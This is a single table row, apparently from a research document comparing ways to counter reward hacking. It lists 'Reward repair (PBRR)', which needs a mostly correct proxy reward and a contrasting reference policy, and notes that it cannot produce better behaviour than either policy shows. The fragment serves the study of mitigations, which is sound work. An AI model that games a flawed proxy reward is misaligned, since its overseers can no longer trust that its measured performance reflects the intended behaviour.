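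| Reward repair (PBRR) | A mostly correct proxy and a reference policy that provides a useful contrast | Better behaviour that neither policy ever shows |
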